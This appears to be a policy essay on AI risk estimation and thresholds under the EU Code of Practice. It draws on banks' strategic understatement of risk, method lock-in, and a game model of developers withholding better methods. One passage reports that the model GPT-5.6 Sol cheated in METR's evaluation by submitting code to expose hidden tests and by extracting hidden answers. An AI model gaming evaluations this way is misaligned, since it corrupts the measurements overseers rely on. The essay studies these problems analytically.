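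A developer can also change the limit instead of the estimate. It might raise the limit from EUR 100 million to EUR 110 million, or apply it only to the risk its AI model adds beyond what competitors' models add. xAI came close to this when it removed its draft thresholds after Grok 4 exceeded some of them, and Anthropic's revisions of its research threshold may be a similar case.

A developer's motive for changing a threshold is hard to infer. Developers wrote their early thresholds with little experience, and a threshold that nobody can measure ought to be replaced. The timing is still a problem, because the developer learns that a threshold is badly drafted at the same moment that it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI's disclosure of preliminary evidence about Astra's cyber abilities is some evidence against a self-serving motive, since the company could have waited for a more favourable result.

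### What banks did when their own estimates set their capital

The best evidence on how companies behave in this position comes from banking. Bank capital is the funding a bank gets from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators want banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. Under Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, they sorted loans into a few broad categories and set a fixed requirement for each. Banks could then make the riskier and more profitable loans within a category without needing more capital.

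The next agreement, Basel II, was supposed to fix this by letting banks use their own risk models. A bank estimated the chance that a borrower would default within a year, and a formula converted that estimate into a capital requirement. Lower estimates reduced the requirement, so banks had an incentive to produce them.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied the new rules in Germany, where they began in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 large ones chose to use their own risk models. These banks switched gradually because the supervisor had to approve the models for each group of loans. For several years, therefore, a firm could have loans from two banks that had both estimated its chance of default, but only one bank's estimate affected how much capital that bank needed.

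For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not, although both banks were estimating the same thing and their figures should have been about equal. For a typical firm, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues also compared the estimates with what happened to the loans up to 2012. By their rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the required capital for loans under the new approach by EUR 34.7 billion, or 76%. The estimates that did not affect capital showed no such bias.

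An unexpectedly bad economy should have affected both sets of estimates, so it does not explain this well. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, so they seem to have known these loans were risky. The gap was widest where a low estimate helped the bank most, such as at banks short of capital. It was also wider under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

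Behn and colleagues say that their study is not about outright fraud, and banks do not seem to have gone back and lowered their existing estimates. When a bank moved an existing borrower to the new approach, its estimate for that borrower did not change significantly. The understatement of risk was mostly in new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by more than estimates for loans made in the year before it, with a difference of about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Once capital requirements depended on the risk models, the banks' incentives changed and the models performed worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to control it.

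The supervisor had examined all these risk models beforehand. Banks had to show that they had used a risk model internally for at least three years, and then had to validate it every year. These checks did not prevent the bias, although they are much more demanding than anything the AI Office does with a developer's risk model.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the default probabilities that banks in the United States reported to regulators for loans they had made jointly. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Some banks' estimates were consistently below the median for the same loan, and these tended to be the banks with the least capital. Estimates from a bank with little capital and one with plenty could differ by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a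 typical loan, which determines the capital required, by a third.

Plosser and Santos tested whether banks with little capital gave low risk estimates because they were less cautious and honestly thought their borrowers were safe. They compared each bank with itself over time and found that its estimates fell relative to other banks' when its capital fell. They also looked at interest rates. If a bank believed its low estimates, those estimates should have explained the rates it charged about as well as other banks' estimates did, but they explained the rates less well. The bias was also larger for private companies, which outsiders know less about and whose risk banks have more discretion in estimating. The version published in 2018, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, has the same main findings.

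Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, studied banks' estimates of trading losses, which can be checked against actual losses within days. Banks report a level of daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, a bank with accurate estimates should exceed that level 0.63 times a quarter on average. Across 497 quarterly observations of large banks in the US, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013, the average was 0.54, close to the expected rate, but it was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 during it.

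Volatile markets could account for much of that rise, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded the level it had reported 1.17 more times in the next quarter, more than double the average. Low capital should have no such effect if banks report honestly, because a bank that takes bigger risks is supposed to report a bigger figure. The effect was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate estimates.

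Regulators penalised banks whose losses exceeded their risk estimates five or more times in a year, through closer scrutiny and higher capital requirements. Banks just over this limit had almost five times as many such losses in the next quarter as banks just under it. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank over the limit has already incurred much of the penalty, so it has less to lose from understating its risk further. For a bank short of capital, a lower requirement now may also be worth a possible penalty next year.

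In the study closest to the ransomware example, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on how banks estimated their trading risk. The reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data that a bank chose. Banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods, all of which the rules allowed.

### From bank loans to AI models

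The conditions that led banks to understate risk also apply to AI developers. They know more than the regulator, have discretion over the method, and gain from a low risk estimate. The AI Office does not approve risk models in advance, and it has far less experience judging them than bank supervisors had.

A bank saved some capital with every reduction in its estimate, but the ransomware developer benefits only if a reduction brings its estimate below the limit. It gains a great deal by going from EUR 102 million to EUR 99 million and nothing by going from EUR 60 million to EUR 50 million. Adjusted estimates are therefore likely to cluster just below developers' limits. With perhaps ten companies preparing such estimates, however, there may never be enough estimates to detect a cluster.

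Most developers also have less incentive to understate risk at present, because they rely on capability thresholds and no decision depends on their risk estimates. The pressure is likely to shift to the capability tests, where a developer could put less effort into drawing out the AI model's abilities. If regulators later tie launches to estimated risk, as SaferAI and others would like, developers will have the same motive to understate it that the banks had.

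The largest difference between bank and AI risk estimates is that researchers could compare the banks' estimates with events, because borrowers default every year and trading desks lose money every week. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so researchers will find it much harder to show that a developer is understating the chance of one. The developer is therefore unlikely to be caught, which makes understatement more tempting than it was for banks. Ransomware and other frequent crimes fall in between, since at least some outcomes can be checked.

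Plosser and Santos's method requires several estimates of the same quantity, but no data on outcomes. Two developers rarely estimate the risk of the same AI model, but they all need estimates of the same baselines, such as the number of ransomware gangs without AI. If one Model Report put that number at 200 and another at 400, the AI Office could ask both companies why, and check whether each company's choices consistently favoured a lower uplift estimate. The AI Office would need the baselines in a comparable form, which the Code does not require.

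Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler and more transparent rules might work better than those based on complex risk models, because they leave banks less discretion. Later banking rules limited how far a bank's own estimates can reduce its required capital. For AI, this is an argument for plain capability tiers. But Basel I's simple, broad categories treated very different loans alike, and capability tiers similarly treat every AI model below the hospital tier alike, whatever its estimated uplift.

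### One AI model, three measurements

Capability measurements can also depend heavily on which scoring rule the evaluator chooses. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to find its time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In some tasks it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and had to decide how to score the attempts in which the model cheated.

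| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Each rule can be defended. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense because the model has not shown that it can do the task, but this understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Discarding the attempt avoids assuming either success or failure, but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. If a developer had defined a risk tier as a time horizon of 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the tier under the standard rule and above it under the other two.

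This shows how much a convention can matter, but it is not evidence that anyone manipulated the result. METR applied its usual rule, published the alternatives next to it, and said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the text before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but also that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Whether a paid or invited assessor can be independent is a separate problem.

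METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The time horizon estimate would have been the most precise input, but it hardly affected the decision about the model's risk tier. METR was probably right to set it aside.

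### Registering assumptions in advance

One way to stop a developer from choosing assumptions to suit the result is to make it choose them beforehand. Similarly, medical researchers register the main outcome they will measure before a trial starts. Before testing a new model, an AI developer could give the AI Office a written record of its scenarios, baseline, method for selecting experts, scoring rules, safety margin and risk limit.

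Registration in advance would suit the method of Murray and colleagues quite well, because the developer could register the experts' curve from test scores to probabilities before testing the AI model. It could not then respond to a bad score by asking the experts to lower their estimate, for example from 7% to 6.9%. But the developer would still control the testing and could get a lower probability by trying less hard to bring out the AI model's abilities, so registration would have to cover the testing procedure too.

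Some assumptions registered in advance will turn out to be wrong. Jackson and colleagues want risk modellers to record the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it, and to update a risk model when the evidence changes, for example when somebody documents a new kind of attack. A developer bound to its registered figures could not do this. One compromise is to allow changes but require developers to report the result under both the old and the new assumptions. In the ransomware example, the developer would report EUR 102 million under the registered 7% and EUR 99.4 million under the revised 6.9% in its Model Report, along with the reason for the revision.

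Jackson and colleagues also expect that a system of registered thresholds would need simpler and more repeatable risk models than open-ended analysis does. These models might be less accurate, but a regulator may still find them more useful than sophisticated ones if they are harder for a developer to adjust.

Registering a rule in advance prevents a developer from picking the most favourable one afterwards, but the registered rule may still be a poor one. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR had in effect chosen its convention in advance, because it already had a standard rule for cheating, yet it did not trust the figure that rule gave.

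Advance registration also does not prevent a developer from choosing favourable assumptions at the start. A developer that expects to need a success rate of 6% next year can register 6% this year. The German banks are a rough test, since the supervisor approved their risk models before the estimates were used to set capital requirements, and the estimates were still too low. Advance registration works best against last-minute changes near a limit, such as the one from 7% to 6.9%. To challenge assumptions that were optimistic from the start, the AI Office would need other evidence, such as other developers' baselines, an outside audit or records of real attacks.

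### Thresholds in words

A developer could stop small adjustments from changing the result by dropping the numerical limit. If its criterion were that an AI model must not give criminals "substantial" help, lowering the estimated success rate from 7% to 6.9% would make no difference. To turn a fail into a pass, the developer would have to change its argument about how criminals would use the model, which a reader would be more likely to notice.

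A developer that describes risk in words may never have to change anything, because it could call an uplift of EUR 52 million, EUR 102 million or EUR 162 million "moderate" and defend the word each time. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that thresholds such as "meaningful uplift" point to a real concern but are too imprecise to enforce consistently. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol was "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art" is sensible, but it is hard to say what result would have refuted it.

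A tier based on a specific test is less vague, but the developer still has to interpret its terms. For the hospital tier, that means deciding what counts as a well-defended network, how many attempts the AI model gets, and whether an occasional hint from a tester counts as human help. These questions are easier to settle beforehand than the number of criminal gangs in the world, and an outside evaluator can repeat the test.

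A developer could base the launch decision on such a tier and also publish a numerical estimate, with its inputs and their ranges. In the German data, only the estimates that affected capital showed the bias, so an estimate that does not decide the launch may well be less biased. Officials could use the estimate to compare safeguards or to question where the tier is set. It would influence decisions less, and more slowly, than is assumed in the argument from regulatory demand, but the developer would have less reason to distort it.

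## Whether early rules fix immature methods in place

The third premise of the argument from regulatory demand is that added research would improve developers' risk estimates in time to matter. This requires researchers to find a better method, and developers and the AI Office to then switch to it. They may never switch, because a method that everyone already uses for compliance has advantages unrelated to its accuracy.

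Economists call this lock-in. W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known account in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A technology has increasing returns if each new user makes it more attractive to the next. In a simple version of Arthur's model, people choose between two technologies one after another, and the value of each choice is

value = starting merit + *r* × number of earlier users

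where *r* is what each earlier user adds. One technology eventually gets so far ahead that even people who would have preferred the other choose it. Chance events early on can decide which one wins, and the winner may be the worse of the two.

Suppose ten AI developers choose a risk-modelling method in turn. A quick method starts at 10 points and gains 1 point per earlier user. A deeper method starts at 4 points but gains 3 per earlier user, because it improves a lot with shared data. The first developer compares 10 with 4 and picks the quick method. The second compares 11 with 4 and does the same, as do the other eight. The ten developers get 145 points in total, but would have got 175 if they had all picked the deeper method.

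Suppose a research project raises the deeper method's starting merit from 4 to 11. If the project finishes before the first developer chooses, it changes all ten choices. If it finishes after five developers have picked the quick method, the sixth compares 15 with 11 and still picks the quick method, as do the remaining four.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that such traps are rarer than Arthur's theory suggests, because somebody can usually profit by organising a switch to a clearly better technology. Their objection has some force here, because ten companies and a regulator can agree on a change much more easily than millions of typists can agree on a new keyboard. But the companies and the regulator would need to know which method is better, and nobody can show that yet for rare catastrophes.

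### What would hold a method in place

Templates are the simplest cause of lock-in. A company that fills in METR's sample framework also adopts its headings and its standard for a complete answer. A small compliance team with a deadline has little reason to write its own framework from scratch.

Staff and data are harder to replace than wording. If a developer had paid experts for a curve that converts test scores to probabilities, as in Murray and colleagues' method, the curve would lose much of its value if the developer switched to a method that needs different probabilities.

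The need to compare results also favours keeping the old method. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* points out that documentation is most useful when readers can compare it across AI models. Suppose the ransomware developer reports an uplift of EUR 102 million in spring and, with a new method, EUR 170 million in autumn. The AI Office cannot tell whether the increase comes from a more dangerous AI model or from the new method. The developer could solve this by reporting results from both methods for one period, but it would have to do the work twice.

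Legal safety is another reason to stay with established methods. Proving compliance outside the Code may be more burdensome and time-consuming, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Within the Code, if the AI Office has accepted a signatory's Model Report without complaint, a second report built the same way looks safer than an untested improvement.

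These pressures may already be affecting capability thresholds. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared developers' thresholds for cyber attacks and found that they increasingly share a few elements, such as the discovery of unknown software flaws and the automation of whole attacks. The thresholds generally lacked probabilities and often compared a new AI model with existing ones instead of with a world without AI. OpenAI's first draft framework, from 2023, had proposed a numerical test of whether an AI model more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped the test, for reasons Jackson and colleagues could not establish. So capability thresholds without risk estimates are the immature method most likely to become fixed, and the Code already makes them compulsory for its four specified risks.

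### Three methods in competition

No numerical method holds a comparable position. Murray and colleagues' scenario-based estimation is the most developed, but at least two other methods could also be considered the state of the art.

Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each node is a variable with several possible states and each arrow shows that one variable influences another. Every node has a table of probabilities for its states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. Given new evidence about one node, a computer updates the probabilities of all the others.

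The ransomware example shows what this adds. Suppose again that the AI model is either nearly useless to criminals, with expected losses of EUR 100 million a year, or very useful, with losses of EUR 288 million, and that each case has a 50% chance. The expected loss is EUR 194 million. In a network, usefulness would be one node with arrows to both the number of groups and their success rate, so the two would rise together as they should. Suppose also that a very useful AI model would pass a certain hacking test 80% of the time and a nearly useless one 20% of the time. If the AI model passes, the chance that it is very useful becomes

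(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

and the expected loss rises to about EUR 250 million. Subtracting the baseline of EUR 80 million gives an uplift of about EUR 170 million. If it fails the test, the expected loss falls to about EUR 138 million.

A network can also combine expert opinion with data transparently. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a data set whose size reflects the expert's confidence. If an expert puts the success rate at 7%, with as much confidence as 100 observed attempts would give, the estimate counts as 7 successes in 100 attempts. If investigators then record 6 successes in 50 real attempts, the combined estimate is 13 in 150, or 8.7%.

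The drawback is that somebody has to supply many probabilities. A two-state node with ten two-state nodes pointing to it needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of those ten nodes' states. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to model attackers and defenders who react to each other. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to begin with small or medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions, and their own demonstration covers phishing.

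*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different worry, that analysts choose familiar scenarios and miss the rest. Assessors work through a list of the AI model's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, what it can act on, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm could follow if the model were very good at something, and if it were bad at it. They trace a causal pathway for each hazard, then place the outcome in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

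Broad bands suit risks whose probability cannot be estimated precisely, but they are little help near a limit. If one severity band ran from EUR 100 million to EUR 1 billion, uplifts of EUR 102 million and EUR 162 million would get the same rating. The report card also shows the highest level found in each group of hazards instead of adding the risks together, which keeps the worst risk visible but can hide an accumulation of lesser ones. Ten scenarios at level 5 produce the same maximum as one. Wisakanto and colleagues have put the method into a spreadsheet, which was an early test version when they described it.

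| | Scenario-based estimation | Bayesian network | Adapted probabilistic risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | A chain of steps for each selected scenario | A network of variables that influence one another | A systematic list of hazards, with a pathway for each |
| Inputs | Incident data, test scores, expert estimates | Similar evidence, plus probabilities for combinations of influences | Test results, comparable cases, assessors' judgement |
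| Output | A distribution of yearly losses | The probability of crossing a threshold, updated with new evidence | Risk levels on a report card |
| Main weakness | Omits scenarios nobody selected and often treats inputs as independent | Needs a very large number of probabilities as it grows | Too coarse for close decisions |

The three methods can be combined. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest using Bayesian networks for particular pathways, and their list of hazards could supply scenarios for Murray and colleagues' method. A rule that named one of the three would therefore exclude the other two and discourage combinations, including those nobody has tried yet.

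### Why the workshop favoured several risk models

The workshop of 22 experts did not agree on which model structure suits which AI risk. Jackson and colleagues' report on the workshop lists fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and other options, and notes that if two teams model the same scenario with different structures, comparing their results is a further problem. It warns that these choices are difficult to revisit once a team has made them. Methods can therefore become locked in within a single project before any regulator is involved.

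Most current risk models also describe one attack against one set of defences. Attackers and defenders change their habits from month to month, so the model becomes outdated. A team could add time and feedback to the model, which would require many more uncertain inputs. Or it could keep the model simple and replace it often, which takes less work only if replacement remains easy.

The participants came closer to agreement on using several risk models at once. One reason is that the AI Office and developers ask different questions. Choosing a safeguard requires an accurate account of how an attack unfolds, while deciding whether an AI model has crossed a limit requires a risk model that is clear and cautious near that limit.

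The other reason is that disagreement between risk models is informative. Suppose three methods give ransomware uplift estimates of EUR 70 million, EUR 102 million and EUR 170 million. If the highest estimate comes from letting the number of groups and their success rate rise together, researchers know to study whether the two are linked. A developer that had used only the first method would have reported EUR 70 million without learning that the estimate depends on this assumption.

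Jackson and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where analysts average several models and give more weight to those with better track records. Such a record could build up for ransomware, but for loss of control the weights would be matters of opinion, and it would be more honest to publish the separate estimates than their average.

### Who can declare a method out of date

The Code's "state of the art" standard should work against lock-in, but someone has to decide when the state of the art has advanced. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, notes that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to settle competing claims or when to update what regulators expect. It treats the state of the art as the result of a process that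 involves academics, civil society and independent experts as well as providers.

Eder and colleagues propose three criteria based on EU legal precedent. A method must be available, meaning technically feasible rather than aspirational. It must also be proportionate, with its effectiveness balanced against its burden, and verifiable, so that outsiders can examine the claims made for it.

None of the three methods is clearly best by these criteria. Scenario-based estimation does well on availability, because Murray and colleagues have already applied it to cyber attacks. But its totals are hard to verify, because the human and simulated experts' estimates were so far apart. A network's assumptions are easier to inspect, but a large network could be a heavy burden. Proportionality is the hardest criterion to apply, because it requires an estimate of how effective a method is, and the *International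 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice.

Under the proposed process, somebody monitors where current practice is inadequate, anyone may then submit a better method with evidence, and the AI Office assesses it with help from a panel of scientists. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the memo, adds that the AI Office should keep a register of methods that currently qualify. A register would let a small research group displace an established method without persuading each developer separately. It could also entrench established methods, because developers would feel legally safe using whatever is listed. Giving each entry an expiry date would reduce that danger, since a method would drop off the register unless the AI Office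 decided to keep it.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In nuclear power, a regulator sponsored an immature method, later withdrew some of its support, and eventually adopted it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, in 1975. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex engineered system. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as the loss of cooling, and works back to the broken parts or mistakes that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial mishap and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails.

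The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites, which made the risk look tiny and well understood. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The group also found the study hard to follow and its summary misleading, but it judged the basic method sound and recommended that the Commission use it more widely.

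In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The study's account of how accidents happen was more useful than its overall risk estimate, because it had drawn attention to small leaks and human error while regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe.

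The Commission brought the method back in stages. In 1988 it asked plant operators to search each plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and the operators relied heavily on probabilistic assessment. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using the method more in all its regulation, alongside its existing engineering rules, as far as the quality of the methods and data allowed. Guidance issued in 1998 then defined how the numbers would be used in decisions. For example, it classed the added risk from a change to a plant as very small if the yearly chance of core damage rose by less than one in a million.

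Lock-in was weak here because reactor licences had never depended on the study's total. The Commission could reject the figure without rewriting its rules, and engineers could keep using the trees. Early official use still did some harm. The Commission had put its name to an overconfident number, and the method then took about two decades to become a normal part of regulation.

### Value-at-risk

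Banking regulators put value-at-risk, the measure that Begley and colleagues tested, into their rules at once. Value-at-risk is the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, allowed banks to use their own value-at-risk calculations to set the capital they held against trading losses. Banks had to calculate the figure at a 99% confidence level over ten days and multiply it by at least three.

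Value-at-risk does not measure how bad the worst cases are. Suppose a position has a 0.8% chance of losing EUR 100 million over the period and otherwise loses nothing. Its value-at-risk at the 99% level is zero because the chance of a loss is below 1%, and it would still be zero if the possible loss were EUR 10 billion. Two independent positions with the original EUR 100 million loss have about a 1.6% chance of at least one loss, so their combined value-at-risk is EUR 100 million, even though each has a value-at-risk of zero alone.

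Expected shortfall avoids both problems by averaging the losses in the worst cases. At the 99% level, a position with a 0.8% chance of losing EUR 10 billion has an expected shortfall of EUR 8 billion. Philippe Artzner and three colleagues set out the theoretical case against value-at-risk in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), only three years after the rule.

The rule changed far more slowly than the research. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Basel Committee added a second value-at-risk figure based on a period of market stress. In 2012 it proposed a move to expected shortfall, which it adopted in 2016, and it later postponed the start date to 2023. By then banks had built systems and won supervisors' approval for the old measure. Inertia was one cause of the delay, but value-at-risk is also easier to check against actual losses, and the new rules still use it for that purpose.

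This history weakens the claim that research done now will arrive in time to make a difference. In banking, the research was ready in time, but nobody was obliged to act on it. An AI developer that adopted a 99% rule for yearly losses would repeat the original mistake with more at stake, because the rule could assign zero risk to an AI model with a 0.8% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe.

Nuclear regulators took about as long to accept their method as bank regulators took to replace theirs, so keeping a number out of the rules does not guarantee quick progress. But it makes delay less dangerous, because fewer decisions depend on a faulty figure in the meantime.

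### What immature methods gain from early rules

A method may also stay immature because nobody has to use it. The 1988 request to nuclear operators gave them a reason to hire analysts and collect data on their own plants. Bank rules produced a daily record of forecasts and losses, which Begley and colleagues needed to show that banks understated risk. If regulators had waited for a perfect measure, there would have been much less evidence of the flaws in the one they adopted.

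Regulatory demand has similarly begun to draw in some AI research. Wisakanto and colleagues present their method partly as a way to meet requirements in the third draft of the Code, and Eder and colleagues wrote their memo to explain a term the Code used. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* says that the diversity of developers' tiers has encouraged experiments but made their risks hard to compare, and it argues for a common approach that leaves room for innovation.

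The gain depends on whether the rule produces evidence that can count against the method, as the banks' daily losses did. A developer that wrote "moderate" in every Model Report for ten years would produce none.

### The Code's safeguards and the coming standards

The Code leaves more room for change than the banking rules did. It prescribes no risk-modelling method, so a signatory can switch methods without waiting for an amendment. Signatories also commit to keeping their Frameworks up to date and state of the art, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes, and they must reassess them at least once a year. The chairs recommend reviewing the Code about every two years, which would provide a regular chance to drop bad requirements.

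These safeguards allow signatories to change their methods but do little to prompt them to. A signatory can update every figure in a risk model on schedule without checking whether a different model structure would give a different result. The AI Office could issue guidance asking signatories to run a second, simpler method on their most important scenario every year and explain any large difference. This would take far less work than a full duplicate assessment and would keep at least some staff familiar with an alternative.

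Formal standards could fix early methods in place more firmly than the Code does. European bodies such as CEN-CENELEC would normally turn a broad law into technical detail, but this can take years, according to the think tank interface. The drafters produced the Code in eleven months to fill the gap. Under the Act, providers can rely on the Code until a harmonised European standard appears, and compliance with such a standard creates a legal presumption that a provider has met the duties the standard covers. No harmonised standard for modelling systemic risk appears to exist yet. According to Wisakanto and colleagues, existing international standards on AI risk deal mostly with organisational processes and controls and do not quantify the risk to society.

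The slow pace gives researchers some time, but it will also make the eventual standard hard to change. The standard could sensibly specify how developers record scenarios, baselines, ranges and break-even values, since almost any method needs these and a common format would help outsiders compare results. Prescribing a formula for combining them would be premature while experts disagree about the structure.

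### When early research helps and when it does harm

Research has the most influence on choices that developers have not yet made and will later find hard to reverse. One example is the format of baselines for cyber attacks. A few months' work on how to count criminal groups and attempts could shape the first harmonised standard, which would make every later Model Report easier to check. If the same work came after ten companies had built incompatible records, they would have to convert those records to use the results. Research also has more influence when results come in quickly enough to expose an error, and when the AI Office has a person or panel with the authority to act on them.

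Early research does the most harm when it makes an untested method credible enough for regulators to base a launch limit on its result. For ransomware, police and insurers might notice within a few years that losses far exceeded the estimates. For loss of control, a method could pass every AI model for a decade, come to seem reliable because nothing had gone wrong, and still miss the one case it was meant to catch. Until someone can test at least parts of such a method, researchers would do better to publish its assumptions and rival estimates than to give the AI Office a single number to write into a rule.

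## Developers' incentives to improve or hold back risk assessment methods

The fourth premise of the argument from regulatory demand is that developers and their contractors would not do the research anyway. Developers have the staff, test results and usage data to do it, and the Code requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods. But that duty also gives a developer a reason to withhold a better method. Once a developer publishes a better way to model ransomware, the AI Office can ask every signatory, including that developer, why it still uses the old one.

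The burden that improving methods places on developers is clearest for capability tests. Samwald and colleagues list a material improvement in evaluation methods among the developments that can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report. They do not list improvements in risk-modelling methods, but a better method would count if it suggested that an earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. A developer that publishes a better method could therefore have to redo its own reports within months.

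### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B have the same improved but unpublished method for modelling ransomware. If either publishes it, the standard rises for both, and each incurs EUR 10 million in costs from expert panels, repeated assessments and later launches. A developer that publishes also loses EUR 1 million in staff time and secrecy, but gains EUR 3 million worth of credit with customers, recruits and the AI Office. The table shows A's payoff first and B's second, in millions of euros. All figures are imaginary.

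| | B publishes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | −8, −8 | −8, −10 |
| A withholds | −10, −8 | 0, 0 |

If B withholds, A does better by withholding too, because a payoff of 0 is better than −8. If B publishes, the standard rises whatever A does, so A does better by publishing and taking the credit, because −8 is better than −10. The game therefore has two stable outcomes: both companies publish or both withhold. Both prefer to withhold, and they can reach that outcome without an agreement, since each only has to expect the other to withhold. If the credit were worth less than the EUR 1 million that publishing costs, A would withhold whatever B did.

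When B withholds, A publishes if

credit + sales won from B > cost of publishing + A's cost of meeting the higher standard

In the table, the left side is 3 and the right side is 11. Suppose instead that A already uses the method routinely, so the higher standard costs it only EUR 1 million. B has nothing similar, needs six months to catch up, and loses EUR 3 million of sales to A in the meantime. The left side is now 6 and the right side is 2, so A publishes and gains EUR 4 million. It would publish even without any credit. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. This strategy can spread a good method, but A would have the same motive to promote a mediocre method that was cheap for A and expensive for B.

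The AI Office could reward the first developer to publish, perhaps with public recognition or a faster reading of its next report. In the original game, the reward would have to be worth more than EUR 8 million. A reward of EUR 5 million would change nothing, because A would still lose EUR 3 million by publishing alone. A reward of EUR 9 million, split equally if both publish, would make publishing the better choice whatever the other developer did. A would get 1 instead of 0 if B withheld, and −3.5 instead of −10 if B published. Both would then publish and end up worse off than if both had withheld, although the public would have the method.

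If a university group publishes the method first, A and B have to pay the EUR 10 million whatever they do. Neither gains anything by withholding its own version, so each publishes to get the credit. The prospect of outside publication can be enough. If A thinks an outsider will soon publish the same method with probability *q*, its own publication adds only (1 − *q*) × 10 to its expected costs. It publishes when

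3 − 1 > (1 − *q*) × 10

which means when *q* is above 80%.

Weak enforcement also lowers the expected cost of publishing. If A saw only a 10% chance that the AI Office would hold anyone to the new method, the expected cost of a higher standard would be EUR 1 million, and A would publish. But rivals would then have little reason to adopt the method. This may be close to the current situation, because the standard is hard to enforce.

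With about ten developers, holding back is less stable than the table suggests, because it ends as soon as one of them publishes. If each developer had an independent 10% chance of finding it worthwhile to publish, the chance that all ten would hold back would be only about 35% (0.9^10).

Another assumption of the game is that the better method costs more to use. A developer has much less to fear from publishing a method that makes assessments cheaper or justifies a smaller safety margin. It will therefore probably favour such methods in its published research and keep more of the methods that reveal larger risks in-house.

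### What developers publish

Developers publish many capability tests, which they would be especially reluctant to do if fear of a higher standard were their main influence. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released PaperBench, which tests whether an AI model can reproduce the results of research papers. The credit, or the usefulness of having others adopt and improve a test, seems to outweigh the fear. However, most of this work was published before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, so it is weak evidence of how developers will behave under them.

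Developers have published much less on risk modelling. Ziosi and colleagues call the field nascent and describe three emerging approaches, one of them from a developer. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose representative cyber attacks, identified the steps that cost attackers most, and estimated how far AI would reduce those costs. They drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks recorded by Google's threat analysts, a collection few outsiders could have assembled. The other two approaches, by Murray and colleagues and by Wisakanto and colleagues, came from non-profit groups. Three examples are a small sample, but they suggest that outsiders contribute a large share of the published methods.

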